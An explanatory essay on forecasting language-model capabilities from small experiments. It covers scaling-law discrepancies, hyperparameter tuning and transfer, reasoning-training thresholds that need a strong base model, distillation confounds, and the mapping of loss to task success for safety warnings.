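In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that the best size for a language model grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of text as compute to the power of 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues later put both exponents at about 0.5. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer following the first rule would make the model about 155 times as large and use 6.5 times as much text, while one following the second would increase both about 32 times. Developers initially followed the first rule, so they made GPT-3 and several later models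 too large and trained them on too little text.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found the causes by reproducing the Kaplan result and then correcting the method step by step. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on one of two datasets, and results on the other were similar.

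| Method | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with no schedule | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

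The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues got that figure by adjusting a raw exponent of 0.88 to account for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text used in each training step).

The final layer of a language model gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Omitting this layer from the compute count understates compute by about 10 percent in the larger models but by about 90 percent in the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model by raising the learning rate gradually over about 1.6 billion tokens, which for many small models was as long as the whole run should have been. Those models had to train for too long to get past the warm-up, so the best model for a small budget looked smaller than it really was. The batch size was also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred training steps. Correcting the learning-rate schedule, which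 Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, changed the scaling exponent by only 0.03.

The main errors were worst in the smallest models, so they changed the line's slope instead of moving all of it up or down. The errors were not visible in the quality of the fit, since the line accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation with Kaplan's method and 99.7 percent after all the corrections.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) produced nearly the same error from the Chinchilla formula itself. They simulated 20 models, ranging from about 800 parameters to 1.6 billion, and left the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of the count. These make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, and more than half of smaller models. The best-fitting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies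 0.46 to 0.51. The true relationship was slightly curved, but a straight line fitted well over the range of sizes Kaplan had used. A new paradigm will raise the same question of what to count, and the answer may be less obvious. In spiking networks, for example, the amount of computation depends on how often the units fire.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested whether very small, thoroughly tuned models can give a good scaling law. They fitted curves to transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters, compared methods on models with 67 million and 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. The largest test runs used about 64 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. At each size, the team tried random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and warm-up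 length, and fitted the curve to the best results.

With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit reliably. A clear law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The number of combinations mattered most. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error on the test models by 98 percent, but the law was recognizable without this step. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's findings because Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted loss, and the counting method affects loss predictions much less than it affects the best model size.

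Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one this good for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger one. With 16 tries, the chances rise to 73 and 99 percent. Coming within 0.1 bits is still a loose standard, because an error of that size can distort a fitted curve.

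Equal tuning effort at every size leaves the small models worse tuned than the large ones. Their losses are too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings lowered the loss a lot in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. The opposite error occurs when a researcher tunes the smallest model well and reuses its settings for all the others. The larger models do worse than they should, and the curve flattens too early.

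Thorough tuning is practical because the models are so small. When the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of the size. One run with 1 billion parameters therefore uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 combinations of settings at each of the four sizes in the fit would take about a third as much compute as the large run.

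However, the results depend on knowing roughly which settings to search. Lourie and colleagues drew learning rates from a range spanning four powers of ten, which years of work on transformers had shown to be sensible. If a new kind of system required searching eight powers of ten, and the extra range contained nothing useful, the share of good settings would halve. Researchers might also not know which settings matter.

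### Why good small runs still don't settle large-scale questions

Even with thorough tuning, Lourie and colleagues warn against relying on extrapolated numbers alone. They fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of the loss floor.

They then applied their method to whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep signals at a steady size, should go before or after each block of computation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Using models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, the team found that this design scaled better across the sizes they tested. But the curves implied that the other design would win at some larger size if the team let each design have its own loss floor, though not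 if they assumed a shared one. They chose the standard design partly because it was much easier to tune. This is encouraging evidence that small runs can pick the better design, although the team already knew the accepted answer.

### Carrying settings up to larger models

A forecaster also needs good settings for the larger runs, where trying hundreds of combinations takes too much compute. *Hyperparameter transfer* means finding good settings on small models and using a rule to adapt them to larger ones. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes two main approaches.

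One is to fit a scaling law to the settings themselves. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, give a typical example:

η = c·N^α·D^β and B = d·D^γ

Here η is the best learning rate, B is the best batch size, N and D are parameters and training tokens as before, and the other symbols are constants fitted to small runs (α and β are not the Chinchilla exponents). These rules can fail like any other extrapolation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters and found that the best learning rate at large scale was higher than the rule predicted. In one test, they fitted the rule to short runs of the largest model, using 13 percent of the compute of a full search. The predicted learning rate was so low that the model would have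 needed 17 percent more compute to reach the best loss. When they instead predicted how far each step changes the direction of the weights, the extra compute fell to 1.2 percent.

The other approach is to build the network so that the best settings hardly change with size. Each unit adds up signals from the previous layer. In an untrained network the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the width. Training corrections tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the width. With the same learning rate, each step therefore changes a wide network more than a narrow one. In an example in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate worked very badly in the wide one.

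*Tensor Programs V* addresses this problem with maximal update parametrization, which compensates for width layer by layer. With Adam, the most common training algorithm for transformers, the method makes the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width, so layers four times as wide get a quarter of the rate. It also changes the starting weights of the output layer. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion and beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the large model's pretraining. The method does not cover every setting, and its theory covers changes in width but not in depth or training time.

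A new paradigm starts without either tool. Fitted rules need good runs at several sizes, and the forecaster is still trying to get those. A parametrization depends on how signals and corrections pass through the particular network. Researchers brought mixture-of-experts to language modelling in 2017, but *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still describes extending the method to such models as an open challenge. One difficulty, noted in *Complete-muE* (2026), is that each expert processes only part of every batch. If the router picks 8 of 288 experts for each token, an average expert gets one thirty-sixth of the tokens, so a batch size that suits the whole model may not suit the experts. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives new rules by requiring well-scaled updates in every expert as well as in the network as a whole.

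Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to solve a similar problem in *Chimera* before they could fit a scaling law to a new image and video model. The model's parts grow at different rates as it gets larger, so scaling learning rates by overall width would have given some parts the wrong rate. The team worked out a separate ratio for each part, tuned a small version and transferred the settings to models up to four times as wide and eight times as deep.

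Existing rules sometimes work for architectures that their theory does not cover. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text. The theory behind the original parametrization does not cover state-space layers, but the best learning rate stayed the same at every width in all seven designs tested. A rule derived specially for state-space models did worse, and no method passed a standard check for predicting whether settings will transfer, including the one that worked. The team tested learning rates spaced about a factor of three apart, so smaller shifts could have gone unnoticed. They attribute the success mainly to Adam, which adjusts the size of each parameter's updates. A new design trained with Adam might therefore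 be able to use existing rules, but researchers would have to test this at several sizes. Learning-rate rules may not apply to a system that doesn't learn by gradient descent, because it may not have a learning rate.

### When the ranking changes with scale

The best method at small scale may not be the best at large scale, as with the short-answer and long-answer recipes in reasoning training. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) looked for such reversals among ten architectures, using models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table shows the pretraining loss for three of the architectures.

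| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.55 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search over designs, led at the smallest size and then fell behind. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the lead was only 0.02 and the model had more parameters (19 million against 16 million). The differences in how much the models improved with size are clearer. Performer, which approximates attention to reduce compute, improved much less than the standard transformer. But all the models used the same training schedule, so some of these differences may come from tuning.

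*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The transformer was already ahead in the smallest runs, so those runs gave the right ranking but greatly understated its advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs may have scaled worse partly because researchers know less about how to tune them. By contrast, later improvements to the transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested.

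The advantage grows when the newer method has a larger exponent. Suppose the loss above a shared floor falls as C^(−b₁) for the old method and C^(−b₂) for the new one. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, it uses G times as much compute as the new method needs for the same loss, where

G = k·C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

and k is a constant. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.08, G grows as C^0.25. If the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one at 10^18 FLOP, the two are equal at 10^22. At 10^24, the old method needs about three times as much as the new one.

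### A new method that looks weak when small

A poor result at a single small budget is therefore weak evidence that a new method will stay behind. The method may be badly tuned, or it may have a high prefactor and a steep slope. A forecaster needs to measure the slope, which is hard to do precisely. Suppose the small runs cover a hundredfold range of compute. If poor tuning makes the loss above the floor 10 percent too high at the bottom of that range, a true exponent of 0.06 will look like 0.08, and the forecaster may predict an overtaking that never happens. If the same error occurs at the top of the range, a true exponent of 0.08 will look like 0.06, and the forecaster may miss an overtaking that does happen.

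More tuning can help tell these cases apart. If the best loss at some size is still falling after hundreds of combinations of settings, the runs are not yet good enough to compare. Lourie and colleagues also found that the best scores in a random search follow a predictable distribution once the search gets close to the optimum, so a different pattern suggests the search has missed the best settings. They recommend training a few widely separated model sizes rather than many similar ones, which also makes the slope easier to measure.

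Most methods that look weak in small runs will probably stay weak at larger scale. Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer generally had the best scaling slope of the ten architectures, and several of the others scaled much worse. But the transformer's growing lead over LSTMs shows that one exception can matter more than all the other cases combined. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers would tend to discard such methods before finding this out.

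For a safety forecast, the useful result is a range of compute budgets at which the new method might catch up. In the example above, the two methods are equal at 10^22 FLOP if the new method's exponent is 0.08, at 2.5×10^21 if it is 0.085, and at 10^23 if it is 0.075. An uncertainty of ±0.005 in the exponent therefore produces a fortyfold range in the compute needed to catch up.

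## Methods that only work on top of a large pretrained model

A new method can also look hopeless in small runs because it needs a capable model to start from. Reasoning training is the clearest example. Developers take a pretrained model, called the base model, and train it further using the correct answers it happens to produce. A forecaster can shorten this further training as much as necessary, but shrinking the base model may remove the effect.

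### Why a small base model can give a flat line

Many studies of reasoning training use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares the score of each attempt at a problem with the average for that problem. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The same is true if every attempt succeeds, but that is rare on hard problems.) If the base model solves a problem with probability p and makes k attempts, the chance of at least one correct attempt is

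1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 16, this comes to 81 percent when p = 0.1 and 0.16 percent when p = 0.0001. One of DeepSeek's experiments used 32 problems per training step, with 16 attempts at each. The table shows how many of the 32 would be useful on average if they all had the same p.

| Chance of solving a problem (p) | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Useful problems per step |
|---|---|---|
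| 0.1 | 81% | 26 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.05 |

Over 1,000 steps, the strongest base model gets about 26,000 useful problems and the weakest gets about 50. On a graph of pass rate against second-stage compute, the strongest model's curve would rise and the weakest model's would stay flat, even though the method is the same. Someone who had enough compute to run only the weakest model would reasonably conclude that the method doesn't work.

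*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on the AIME mathematics competition for a dense model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved a lot. The small models also began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, so a shortage of correct attempts may be only part of why they didn't improve.

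The threshold depends on how often the base model solves the training problems. That rate depends on the model's pretraining data as well as its size, so the threshold isn't a fixed number of parameters. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps, and it reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Problems also vary in difficulty, so a weak model may learn from the easiest ones first and then from harder ones. Its score could therefore stay flat for a long time before it rises.

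A rare ability is hard to tell from an absent one. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 53 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row. It would still succeed at least once in about 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts, which is enough to learn something.

### How much compute the second stage takes

The second stage has often been cheap compared with pretraining, though the published shares depend on what one counts.

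| Model | What the figure covers | Second stage | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Epoch AI's estimate of arithmetic | 6×10^23 FLOP | About 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek's own count of chip time | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning only | About 1.5×10^23 FLOP | About 0.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Reinforcement learning only | About 4×10^19 FLOP | Under 0.01% |

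The 5.5 percent is DeepSeek's figure divided by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's figure includes 101,000 GPU-hours for a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and 5,000 for creating training data. Epoch AI got its 20 percent by estimating how many tokens the model had to generate and converting them into FLOP. Both percentages can be right only if each chip did about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per hour in the second stage as in pretraining. That is unlikely, so the 20 percent is probably too high. Neither percentage includes DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

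The other two shares leave out even more. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports 140,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the largest model in Nvidia's series, but that model had first learned from reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes only 90 steps of reinforcement learning for Microsoft's model, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Before that, the model had trained on 16 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as Epoch AI estimates it generated during reinforcement learning. Many of the 16 billion came from worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini.

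Some developers now spend much more on the second stage. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models at $2.6 million, about nine times DeepSeek's total for R1. Grading the answers accounted for 12.7 percent of that cost, and counting only the model's own tokens would leave that out.

A second training stage that uses little compute does not count as a small run for a scaling law if its base model took a lot of compute to train. Microsoft used 4×10^19 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which is well within the range of the Chinchilla sweeps, but the result depended on an existing 14-billion-parameter model. A researcher with only 4×10^19 FLOP in total could pretrain a model with roughly 600 million parameters and would have no compute left for the second stage.

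Early warning is harder for a method that needs a strong base model. Its first clear success may come on a model that is already among the largest available, and there may be no smaller successes to fit a curve to. If a method works at every scale, researchers can usually study small versions long before anyone can afford a large one.

### Keeping the base model fixed

The simplest way around the problem is to use a large base model and vary only the second stage. Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL curves show that this can produce usable forecasts for a given base model. The compute required is manageable because each experiment reuses the same pretraining.

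Cheng and colleagues also kept the base model fixed in each of their experiments on sampled attempts. The experiments used three base models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and took about 120,000 GPU-hours. For the main experiments, they sorted problems by how often one of these models already solved them. That model solved the easy problems in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones in at most one attempt in 16.

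Making more attempts per problem raises the chance of a success, but on the hard problems this helped with the threshold only up to a point. The best number of attempts levelled off sooner than on the easy problems, and models that made 512 attempts at each problem finished with lower scores. Most of the extra attempts went to problems that the model still couldn't solve, and they used compute that could have gone to more updates on the problems it could solve. A model with p = 0.0001 would need about 16,900 attempts per problem to get the same 81 percent chance of a success that a model with p = 0.1 gets from 16, so making up for a weaker base model with extra sampling takes far more compute.

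The best training recipe also depended on problem difficulty. Two penalties, which keep the model's answers varied and close to its original behaviour, helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones. Difficulty here is relative to the base model, so a problem set that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. Settings tuned on the small model could then be wrong for the large one.

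### A ladder of base models

Because each fitted curve holds for only one base model, researchers who want to know how a different one would respond can repeat the second stage on a whole family of models. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this with the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained the models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of 500 held-out problems that each got wrong. They fitted

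log L = −k(N)·log X + E(N)

k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of wrong answers, X is second-stage compute or data, and N is the number of parameters. For any one model, L follows a power law in X with exponent −k. Larger models learn faster because k increases with N, but k approaches a maximum, K_max. It reaches half of K_max when N equals N₀ and nine tenths when N is nine times N₀.

Constants fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would improve. This is the closest reasoning training has come to an ordinary scaling-law test, because the prediction is for a separate, larger model rather than the rest of the same run. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest Llama model solved only about 50 percent of the problems, compared with 59 percent for the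 largest Qwen model.

The test extrapolated only a short distance, to a model 2.25 times as large as the biggest one in the fit. The formula also has no rule for how E, which sets the overall level of the curve, changes with model size, so it can predict how steeply a larger model will improve but not its level. The gains in learning speed became smaller above 32 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one at low compute because it could train for more steps. Tan and colleagues could not check whether the gains kept shrinking at larger sizes, because the Qwen2.5 family stops at 72 billion parameters.

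Even the smallest Qwen model followed the curve, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model made no progress on AIME. The choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Tan and colleagues used a collection that its creators had filtered for difficulty, presented the problems from easiest to hardest, and tested the models on problems from the same collection. Every model they tested seems to have been above the threshold for at least some of these problems. For an ability that only the largest models have, the smaller models' results would form a flat line, leaving little to fit a curve to.

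The ladder also measured a narrow skill. Training improved scores on other mathematics tests but hardly helped with programming or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Fine-tuning small models to find a threshold

Another approach tries to locate the threshold from below. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which models score no better than chance until they reach a certain pretraining loss, and then start to improve. They described this with the formula

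score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level and A is the rate of improvement. E is the loss at which improvement begins, not the loss floor of the Chinchilla formula. Fine-tuning (further training on solved examples of the task) moved this threshold towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. The team fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and fitted a curve to the threshold as it moved. They then extrapolated the curve to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

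They fitted the curve to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The method could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. By the original Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 at around 10^22 FLOP takes about five times the compute. In compute terms, a forecast that barely passed could therefore be off by more than the entire range over which the method extrapolates. However, the forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter snapshots had errors well under 0.1.

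Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model solved only 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that a model trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also warn that the method may not carry over to other architectures, to models trained on another model's answers, or to agents that must combine many skills.

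Later work has looked for other early signs. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) describes a measure that outperforms proxy models 7 to 13 times larger at predicting scores on reasoning benchmarks where ability appears suddenly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when an ability would appear within a training run. In 30 small transformers, the formation of one internal component predicted when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically with a lead of about 15 percent of the training run. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. A rule that combined several signs avoided these errors. To use this approach, researchers must know which component forms before the ability appears, and for a new paradigm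 they usually won't.

### When small models learn from large ones

Fine-tuning can bring a small model above the threshold, but the solved examples used for it often come from a stronger model. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, makes results from small models hard to interpret, as these AIME 2024 scores from *DeepSeek-R1* and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) illustrate.

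| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 43.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation from R1 | 55.5% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | Distillation from R1, then reinforcement learning | 69.8% |

Distillation from a model with 671 billion parameters brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a score of 55.5 percent, and reinforcement learning then added about 14 points, bringing it to nearly 70 percent. Crediting the whole score to reinforcement learning would overlook the larger model, which supplied most of the ability and whose training is not counted in the small model's compute budget.

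If the small models on a scaling curve are distilled, the lower end of the curve will be too high. The curve will look too flat, the threshold may disappear, and the forecaster may underestimate what a larger base model would gain. A forecaster could also wrongly conclude that a method fails because it doesn't improve a distilled model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that had been further trained with reinforcement learning, and most showed no meaningful improvement. Only one, DeepScaleR, improved clearly across benchmarks. Since the models had already learned from R1, these results are little evidence of how the method would work on a fresh base model.

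Reasoning examples from other models can also contaminate the pretraining text by accident. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for its test because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. A completely new paradigm would have no teacher to learn from, so only results from undistilled models are a fair guide to how it would first develop.

### Who can run these studies

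When the strongest base models are closed, only their developers can test a new second stage on them, and they publish little about such experiments. Outsiders have to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. If the best closed model is above the threshold for a new method and the best open one is below it, outside researchers will see no improvement while the developer sees rapid progress.

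Tan and colleagues could build their ladder only because two companies had released whole families of open models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) accompanies the release of a 550-billion-parameter base model and data for the later training stages, so outsiders can now study second-stage methods on a very large base.

Academic groups still need money for the chips. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a cost of about $4,500 for DeepScaleR, which a university group can afford. Cheng and colleagues used 120,000 hours on a newer chip, which would cost about $300,000 even at the $2.49 an hour that the same paper gives for an H100. Finding good settings adds to the cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open 32-billion-parameter model, reports that its developers had to run each later stage several times because the best settings depend on the base model. Most academic groups therefore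 can't afford a proper ladder with large models at the top, even if the models are free.

### Tools and teams of agents

The threshold can be sharper for agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools such as web browsers and code editors. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish 12 percent of tasks, while one that gets each step right 63 percent of the time will finish about 0.01 percent. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent for the first agent and 0.16 percent for the second. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, and developers can reward partial progress, so the gap is usually smaller. But a moderate difference between base models can still determine whether training works.

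Researchers often use larger models to help start training small agents. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned from 1,198 successful examples generated by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, before starting reinforcement learning. A related DeepSeek model also helped score their travel plans. The results therefore don't show what the small models could have learned on their own.

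Starting with a larger model avoids this problem but leaves little data on scaling. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 74-billion-parameter model's score on a tool-use benchmark from 48 to 56 percent. Its developers don't know whether longer training would have helped. Tan and colleagues leave the scaling laws of systems with tools, memory or several cooperating agents to future research.

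Forecasting the performance of a team of agents built on a frontier model poses the same problem as forecasting reasoning training. If a team of small models fails because its members can't follow a plan or check each other's work, that is weak evidence about how a team of stronger models would do. Forecasters can keep the model fixed and vary the number of agents, or keep the team fixed and try progressively stronger models, but both approaches have the same limits as in reasoning training. A team can also cross a threshold without any training of its own. A way of organising agents that failed last year may start working when a developer switches to a better model, and a forecast based only on the compute used for the team would miss the change.

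## From predicted performance to predicted danger

A performance forecast can serve as a warning only if it links the predicted number to something the system would be able to do. Even an exact prediction of the loss of next year's largest model wouldn't show whether the model could break into a computer network, because loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns network security. An Elo rating wouldn't show this either, because it only compares agents with each other.

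### The two-step forecast

Forecasters often make this link in two steps. A scaling law predicts loss from compute, and a second curve, fitted to existing models, converts that loss into a success rate on a task. OpenAI instead forecast GPT-4's coding pass rate directly from compute, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes the relationship between compute and task success as often noisy. Loss is a steadier starting point than compute because models with the same pretraining loss tend to do about equally well on a task, even if they differ in size and in how much text they were trained on.

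A common choice for the conversion is a logistic curve:

success = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most the score can rise above b. The score has risen by half of a when the loss reaches L₀, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Errors in the two steps compound. With b = 0, a = 1, k = 20 and L₀ = 2.00, a predicted loss of 2.00 gives a forecast success rate of 50 percent. If the real loss is 1.95, the success rate will be 73 percent. An error of 0.05 is not unusual, since the two Chinchilla fits differ by that much for a model with 1 billion parameters. The conversion curve could also be wrong. If its true midpoint is 2.05 and the real loss is 1.95, the success rate will be 88 percent. On this curve, each error of 0.05 in this direction multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whichever step it comes from. Errors in opposite directions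 would cancel, but a forecaster can't rely on that.

### How often success follows loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the conversion works. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, success improved smoothly and stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The other 28 were irregular. On some, models got worse as loss fell, or got better and then worse. On others, success was very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

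The 39 percent figure is strict in one respect, because a task with a sudden jump counts as irregular even if a logistic curve would fit it afterwards. This strictness is appropriate for a safety forecast, which has to be made before the jump.

Small differences in the test can also change the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and three scaled differently in the two projects. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean curve in one project but changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

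The text used to measure the loss also matters. The researchers compared models pretrained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when the loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. Someone forecasting hacking ability would also have to choose between prose and code, and that choice could determine which of two systems looked more dangerous.

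Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they think better methods might make such forecasts more reliable. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that an untested ability will change smoothly with loss.

### Equal loss and equal ability

The link between loss and ability may be more stable across architectures than across tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 snapshots of language models taken during training. Some were transformers such as Llama, and others were Mamba models, which use state-space layers instead of attention. The team measured each model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions, and fitted

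L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Here E_text and E_test are the loss floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one feature of training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. Switching from Llama to Mamba barely moved it, and changing the model's size, context length or training settings had similarly little effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore have about the same loss on the test questions, even if one is a transformer and the other isn't.

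Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence in the later *Small-Scale Experiments* (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). The name is slightly too strong for the evidence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured "capability" as loss on correct answers, which can fall smoothly without the model succeeding at the task. Their Mamba models' loss on a hard set of science questions followed the curve, but the models never did better than chance on those questions.

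This is also why the correspondence can hold even on the irregular tasks. For example, success on a task may jump at a loss of 2.0 for both architectures. A forecaster can then use an old model to estimate what a new one with the same loss can do, but neither model shows what will happen at a loss no model has reached.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A more flexible method can handle some of the irregular tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 published training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a language model's accuracy over the last 80 percent of its training from its accuracy over the first 20 percent and the probabilities the model gives to individual words.

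On held-out runs, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, so that error came from the conversion step alone. A real two-step forecast would also have to predict the loss.

The average hides large differences between tasks, as the table shows. The simple guess for each task is its average accuracy in the training runs.

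| Task | Error of a simple guess | Logistic curve | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |

The forecasts were excellent on HellaSwag but only slightly better than the simple guess on BoolQ. The small error on MMLU is less impressive because accuracy there varied so little that the simple guess was also fairly close.

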